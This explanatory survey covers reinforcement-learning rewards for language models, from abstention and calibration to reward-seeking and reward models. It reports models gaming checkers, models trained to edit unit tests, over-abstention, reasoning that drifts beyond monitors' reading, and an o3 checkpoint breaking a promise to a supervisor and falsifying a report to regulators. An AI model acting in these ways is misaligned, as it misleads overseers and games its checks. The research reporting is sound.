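Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial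 credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that questions in existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) One model can then adapt to each penalty and do best under all of them, whereas with hidden penalties a cautious model may do best under one and a bold model under another.

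One objection is that models could look facts up, but Kalai and colleagues reply that searches sometimes fail, and binary grading then still rewards a guess. Others argue that hallucinations are inevitable, but a program that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a language model. A harder objection is that sorting answers into "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and defend their scheme as a practical improvement on grading with only two categories.

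Their argument is also about the best strategy for a test, which a model doesn't necessarily learn in training. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group of eight guesses at an unknown birthday contains a right one only about 2% of the time, and otherwise GRPO gets no training signal from it. The pressure to guess must therefore come mostly from questions where guesses succeed more often, though guessing does seem to spread to other questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, and its abstention rate on test questions fell from 32.5% to zero.

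### Experiments with a reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the reward of +1 or −1 with one that also gives 0 for abstaining. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, another set of factual questions, and used a language model to judge the answers. The table gives averages over four test sets, in percent, when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
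|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | two values | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | three values | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | two values | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | three values | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The three-valued reward removed most of the wrong answers but fairly few of the right ones. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, training even raised its share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%, while its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

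Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with retrieved documents on CRAG. The last two columns of this table show scores for the same results under two penalties for wrong answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
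| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 34.7 | +3.1 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure truthfulness as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same rule as their three-valued reward. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, an abstention reward of +0.5 does best, as the threshold formula predicts. The results don't fit the formula perfectly, because with a penalty of 1/3, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%, a reward of 0 still scores 1.4 points higher than −0.5.

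### Models that abstain too much

Gao and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions with the three-valued reward. Qwen abstained on 83.0% of the test questions, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Llama abstained on 53.6%, and its share of right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. The training also raised Llama's abstention rate on a set of reasoning tasks from 2.1% to 28.1% and lowered its accuracy on them by 10.9 points.

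Some loss of right answers is expected, since this reward makes abstaining better than answering when the chance of success is 40%. Qwen's right answers minus its wrong ones still rose from −21.5 to +6.8. But with a batch size of 64, the three-valued reward led a model to abstain on every question. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so the model stopped learning.

Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always gets a positive advantage. Early in training, these groups outnumber those that contain both abstentions and right answers, so the model starts abstaining more often before it has had much chance to improve its answers.

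The KARL method makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of responses. An abstention earns −1 if any response in the group is right and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use rewards of 1 and 0 instead, to encourage the model to try. After training, Qwen answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, and Llama answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. Both models gave more right answers than before training, but Qwen's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by only 2.1 percentage points, a smaller margin than with the simple three-valued reward. One lucky guess in a group makes abstaining count as an error, so KARL can encourage a model to answer when its chance of being right is well below 50%.

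When the whole first stage used rewards of 1 and 0, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. It never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change, keeping the three-valued reward but adding $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group. This leaves the threshold for abstaining at one half and strengthens the push to abstain or answer when $\hat p$ is far from it. The method beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 abstention test sets, but with only one training run per method, this is little evidence of a real gain.

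### How a penalty can silence a model

Excessive abstention can arise even without GRPO's standardisation. Che and colleagues analyse a model that chooses to answer with probability $a$ before writing the answer. The reward's gradient for this choice is proportional to $a(1-a)$, so it nearly vanishes once the model almost always abstains. A KL penalty would normally move the model back towards its original behaviour, but its gradient contains the same factor and also nearly vanishes. The average reward still rises towards zero because the model has stopped losing points, so the training curve looks like progress.

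This collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average. The decisions for different questions must also depend on shared parameters, so that caution learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with leave-one-out REINFORCE. They tracked 500 easy questions, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when they forced it to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once, also stopped answering within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

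The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can make a model refuse questions it can answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers suggest that Wei and colleagues may have avoided this problem because Wei's training questions were easier relative to the penalty.

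### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

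$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At $p=0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

Without the reward for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

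Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness. A deliberately wrong answer then gets a higher reward than an honest attempt unless $p$ is above about 0.65. In a simple task of predicting random draws from five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score always gave an invalid answer, while one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

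The main experiments also used HotpotQA. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other test sets.

| Model | Reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
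| | right/wrong | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| | with Brier term | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | right/wrong | 61.7 | 0.38 | 50.8 | 0.48 |
| | with Brier term | 61.3 | 0.09 | 49.3 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | right/wrong | 62.7 | 0.36 | 65.5 | 0.29 |
| | with Brier term | 61.8 | 0.23 | 65.6 | 0.17 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than 1 point and made stated confidence much more reliable. But on the other tests, confidence was still off by about 20 percentage points. In a separate run on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 without it, at almost the same accuracy.

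A model could also get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 69% with the Brier term and 50% with the right/wrong reward, which is no better than chance.

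They also trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31. This comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the abstention reward, because they had to tell the model not to abstain to measure its confidence. Still, a reward for abstaining teaches a model only to judge whether its chance of success is above one threshold. If the model states its confidence instead, users can choose the threshold after training, perhaps 50% for a pub quiz and 90% for a medical question.

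Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that always reports its confidence can't avoid the training signal by abstaining. They tried it on the mix of questions that had made their models stop answering. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added layer, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states in words.

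They also gave correctness a weight of 2, whereas Damani and colleagues used 1. With a weight of 1, the expected reward is $p^2$, which hardly changes when $p$ is close to zero, so a model has little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. With a weight of 2, the expected reward is $p+p^2$, which rises noticeably with even a small improvement on those questions.

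## What models learn when only the final answer is rewarded

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is the best-known example of large accuracy gains from final-answer rewards. Guo and colleagues started from a model trained only to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

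The responses also grew much longer, and the model began to recheck earlier steps and try other methods. None of this was rewarded directly, but responses that did it presumably reached the right answer more often. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so length mattered.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much training models need to learn harder reasoning. Their public program generates logic puzzles with invented words. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, then several conclusions, only one of which can be proved. The program works backwards from each conclusion to the facts that would prove it, then breaks the proof of every wrong conclusion by removing or reversing one fact or rule. The wrong conclusions look as plausible as the right one, so the model has to search for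 a proof, even though the reward depends only on which conclusion it picks.

The number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law in the depth $D$ of the proof:

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05 for puzzles with only "if-then" rules and 2.60 for puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore takes about 2.1 times as many training steps in the simplest logic and 6.1 times as many in the richest, though training worked at every depth tested. Training on the richest puzzles also raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 points, so some of what the model learned was useful outside the puzzles.

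### New ability or better reliability

A model can become more accurate by learning new methods or by more reliably using methods it already had. Researchers try to tell these apart with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to a problem is right. If a single response is right with probability $p$, Pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. The averages over the two problems are:

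| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has practically lost the ability to solve B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the model trained with DAPO started almost 30 points ahead of its base model, but the base model eventually overtook it.

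Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones, and loses some of the rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, expanded the range of problems their models could solve.

A base model with hundreds of attempts may simply guess some answers, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that guessing explains the base models' lead. Base models also caught up on programming problems,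 where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that the metric is flawed. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ responses has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and spot-checked its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024.

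Yue's manual check used the same criterion, so the two results conflict. Yue's sample is very small and covers only problems the models rarely solve, while Wen's is much larger but depends on an automatic judge. A judge that is more lenient towards a trained model's tidy style would inflate that model's score. Wen and colleagues also cite work in which a trained model stayed ahead at large $k$ on recent programming problems, which suggests the crossover does not always occur.

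Rewarding final answers does not have to make a model lose rare solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones left Pass@256 on MATH unchanged. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the update treats right answers.

Even if training only improves reliability, it can let a model solve problems that it could not solve in practice before. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model takes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of finishing is about $10^{-30}$, so no realistic number of attempts would find the proof. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their test is informative only for problems that a base model can solve in perhaps a thousand attempts, which excludes the hardest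 problems that current models solve.

To solve problems that take many steps, models seem to need training on whole sequences of steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a right/wrong reward on operations such as inserting an item into a list. They trained one version on single operations and the other on sequences of them. The second did well on both kinds of task, while the first hardly improved on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. On tasks that required working through separate branches and merging the results, training on single operations left accuracy near zero on larger problems, even though the model did the single operations almost perfectly.

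He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Supervised fine-tuning did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems, where the model trained with reinforcement learning declined less. This is some evidence that the latter model learned a procedure it could extend. But the tasks are simple and artificial, so it is unclear how far this applies to mathematics or research.

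### Gains from random and wrong rewards

"Spurious Rewards" (2025) makes accuracy gains harder to interpret. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 |
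| A boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For the second row, they used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. Gupta and Joshi report in their review that Llama and OLMo2 models trained with such rewards improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math.

Part of the explanation may be that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the Qwen developers also acknowledge possible contamination, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. If a model has memorised many of the answers,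 almost any training that makes it respond more consistently might raise its score.

Another explanation involves clipping in PPO and GRPO. A random reward has the same average for every response, so its pushes up and down on a token's probability should cancel. Clipping stops them from cancelling when the algorithm takes several gradient steps per batch. If a token has a probability of 90% at sampling time and the clip is 20%, its probability would have to reach 108% before clipping could stop the pushes up, which is impossible, but the pushes down stop counting once it falls below 72%. Overall, clipping favours tokens that were already very likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out Python code that it can't run, and this tends to help it. The share of responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards.

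Other researchers covered in Gupta and Joshi's review calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and they report gains from random rewards on some models outside the Qwen family. They think the strength of the starting model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is, and that a policy with less varied output can also settle on poor solutions. The experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

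*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters too. In its experiments, an OLMo-2 model was trained with random tokens in place of problems and random rewards for its responses. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the random tokens, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because there was no problem to solve and the rewards carried no information, any useful change must have come from behaviour that the instruction brought out. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards.

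In these experiments, correct rewards gave the largest gains and were the only ones that worked reliably on the clean test. But the experiments also show that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence about what a model learned from a reward. Such evidence would be much stronger with a comparison run that used random rewards, more than one family of models, and problems newer than all the models.

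### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Unsound reasoning can earn +1 even without errors that cancel out. A model can test a pattern on three small cases and assume that it always holds, or eliminate two options in a multiple-choice question and guess between the rest. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a more systematic case. The task was to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label, which the checker accepted.

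Training may still favour sound reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does. If a share $p_c$ of responses to a problem have sound reasoning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning.}$$

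As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the update makes sound reasoning more likely. The mathematics is the same as for a noisy answer checker, because the final answer is an imperfect test of sound reasoning, with a false-positive rate of $\beta$ and a false-negative rate of $1-\alpha$.

Suppose 30% of responses are sound, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The average advantage is then +1.06 for a sound response and −0.46 for an unsound one. But about a third of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each of these responses gets +1.16, the same as a sound response with the right answer. These averages also hide differences between kinds of unsound reasoning. A shortcut that reaches the right answer 95% of the time gets the same average reward as sound reasoning, so training doesn't discourage it, and it may spread if it is easier to carry out. The theorem is therefore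 most reassuring for problems whose answers are hard to reach without sound reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues measured the problem in 2022 on grade-school arithmetic. Training on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as training on feedback for each step, and it needed much less labelling. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated those labels. With the best combinations of methods, they reduced the share of wrong final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The models are old and the problems are easy, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that the two kinds of error can change by very different amounts.

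The answer to a proof problem is the reasoning itself. If the task is to show that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, and a checker that looked only at the last line would accept any response that repeated it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. The model lists the problems it finds and scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

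Scores alone were a poor training signal for this grader because it could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues added a second model to check whether the flaws the grader listed were real. They then trained a third model to write proofs and assess them, rewarding both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the self-assessment. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The reward now depends on the reasoning, but it comes from a learned grader that a policy might be able to exploit. Formal proof checkers avoid this risk, but they can't check proofs written in ordinary language.

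### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

Because the reward ignores the working, it does not keep the working readable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) cite examples from newer models that are much stranger than DeepSeek's mixture of English and Chinese, such as "Ear illusions" in the middle of GPT-5's working. They also cite an experiment in which removing illegible passages made models considerably less accurate, so at least some of this text seems to help the model. Readability matters for safety because people who monitor a model's intentions by reading its reasoning need to understand it.

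Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that training on final-answer rewards sets no upper limit on drift. Two models can give the same answers with the same probabilities, and so earn the same reward, even if one reasons in plain English and the other in a private code. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to the text it imitates.

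Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift at any level lowers the maximum reward, and they conclude that developers may have to give up readable reasoning as models advance. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the divergence they use to measure drift covers the answers as well as the working, and people sometimes give wrong answers. As the model's probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity, even if every line of the working is plain English. The divergence also rises slowly, so if people are wrong 10% of the time and the model one time in a million, the difference in their answers adds only about 1.06. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but say that the meaning of the working must then have changed. That follows if the working still leads a human reader to the wrong answer, but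 a model could also write clear, correct arguments that people rarely think of.

In one study, researchers trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, each five times with DAPO and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Three small chat models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. The researchers counted the working as more legible when the chat models guessed that answer more often.

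| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility of RLVR working relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a response as right if its first or last answer is right. The base models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, so Qwen's official score, which used only the last answer, was 20%. About two thirds of Qwen's gain over that score came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour, as Llama and Gemma did, and not when it only has to make existing behaviour more reliable. Llama's and Gemma's working was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning, even for other runs of the same model, so the runs had probably drifted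 in different directions.

The comparison doesn't isolate drift very well. Fine-tuning used solutions written for human readers, so it may have made the models' working easier to read. The rise from 8% to 23% could also come from rare solutions becoming common, which a Pass@k test could have checked. None of these small models became nearly as hard to read as the examples from GPT-5. The result is a plausible account of when drift starts, but there is no measurement yet of how fast it grows in large models.

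### Whether models come to pursue the reward

A model may give right answers because it is trying to solve the problem or because it is trying to satisfy whatever scores it. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the score and the task agree. High reward alone doesn't show which the model is trying to do, since a model can reliably earn reward without knowing that it exists.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research devised a way to tell these apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change these beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership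 prefers double ones, while in the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but not how any model behaves, so the model can't copy a behaviour from them.

Two copies of the model, one trained on each set, then write code. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the share when leadership does, the measure is

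$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The test needs opposing preferences because, in early tests with only one party, models assumed the others would want the same thing, so following the grader could have been a way to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences between the other parties changed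 much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion while leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
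|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap in a test that let the model falsify a report to regulators. Both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, which probably explains why the early checkpoint kept its promise more often than before with either set. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

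Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed much of this change. In separate tests for reward-seeking, graders came up in 30% to 32% of transcripts from both the early and late checkpoints.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained them to pass unit tests. On short Python tasks, the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The test-editing version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain the change.

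In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published versions from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear. This is useful evidence because anyone can inspect the model, the documents and the results. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the recipe doesn't suit it. The null result would be stronger evidence if the same documents had a clear effect on an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader.

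*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions of the model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model said it might be in a test. RLVR is not the only source of this behaviour, since supervised fine-tuning had also increased it before preference training almost removed it. Noticing a test is different from siding with the grader against the user, though a model that never thinks about tests would have little occasion to side with the grader.

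Theory offers one reason why the two models might differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour becomes from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. If a share $\pi$ of responses show the behaviour and their average advantage is $\bar A$, each batch raises the behaviour's log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta = c\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in 1% of responses therefore spreads at first a twentieth as fast as an equally rewarded one that appears in 20%. By this account, reward-seeking needs both a foothold in the starting model and an advantage over simply doing the task.

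Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments about such changes quantitatively. *Physics of RL* supports one such argument, that variety in training gives reward-seeking its advantage. In its simple mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

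Training on varied environments can favour reward-seeking over specialised strategies, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of 1,000 training batches adds 0.01 to the log-weight of the strategies it rewards, and reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times less likely than a strategy that suits only one environment. If all the batches come from one environment, both strategies gain 10 and their relative odds don't change. If the batches are split evenly among ten environments, each specialised strategy gains only 1 while reward-seeking still gains 10, which makes reward-seeking about 8 times as likely as any one of them. This assumes that reward-seeking is equally useful in every environment and carries over fully between them. It also ignores that rare behaviours gain weight slowly at first, so real training would need more batches or more variety.

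The o3 and Olmo results fit this prediction but don't test it. OpenAI hasn't published how varied the o3 training was, and the two models also differ in size, starting behaviour and amount of reinforcement learning, any of which could explain the different results. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. That run is still the closer comparison for developers of frontier models, and not finding the effect in a smaller open model is not a good reason to assume that their models lack it. A more direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on a narrow set of tasks and others on a varied set, then measure each copy with the same documents.

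## How human comparisons become a reward model

To build the preference reward model that scores responses such as letters of condolence, developers first need people to compare some.

### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a short story. For each of 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst.

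The raters were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something harmful, the instructions required raters to put helpfulness first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, so the same two responses could get opposite labels.

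*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset in which raters compare two responses to a prompt. Raters first score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then choose one of six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or say that neither response is valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look closely for small differences, and they asked for three to five raters per pair.

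Other projects collect ratings differently. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* mentions an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, a public website that allows ties, and products that collect only a thumbs up or down. Good data is also expensive. A typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while working out what to ask for.

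### Why raters compare responses

People can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either, so judgements are easier to collect than good examples. Raters could instead score each poem separately, but a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. Comparisons largely remove this difference in strictness because the same person judges both poems.

Comparisons can also reveal smaller differences than marks can. In HelpSteer2, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness mark. Otherwise the two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in marks.

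The drawback is that a comparison shows only which letter is better. Both may be excellent or both may be terrible.

### How often raters agree

On a choice between two responses, raters who chose at random would agree half the time. Real raters do better, but far from perfectly:

| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate raters who produced none of it | 77.3% |
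| Researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project | 73% |
| Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | about 63% |

The last figure comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, and the others from Ouyang and colleagues.

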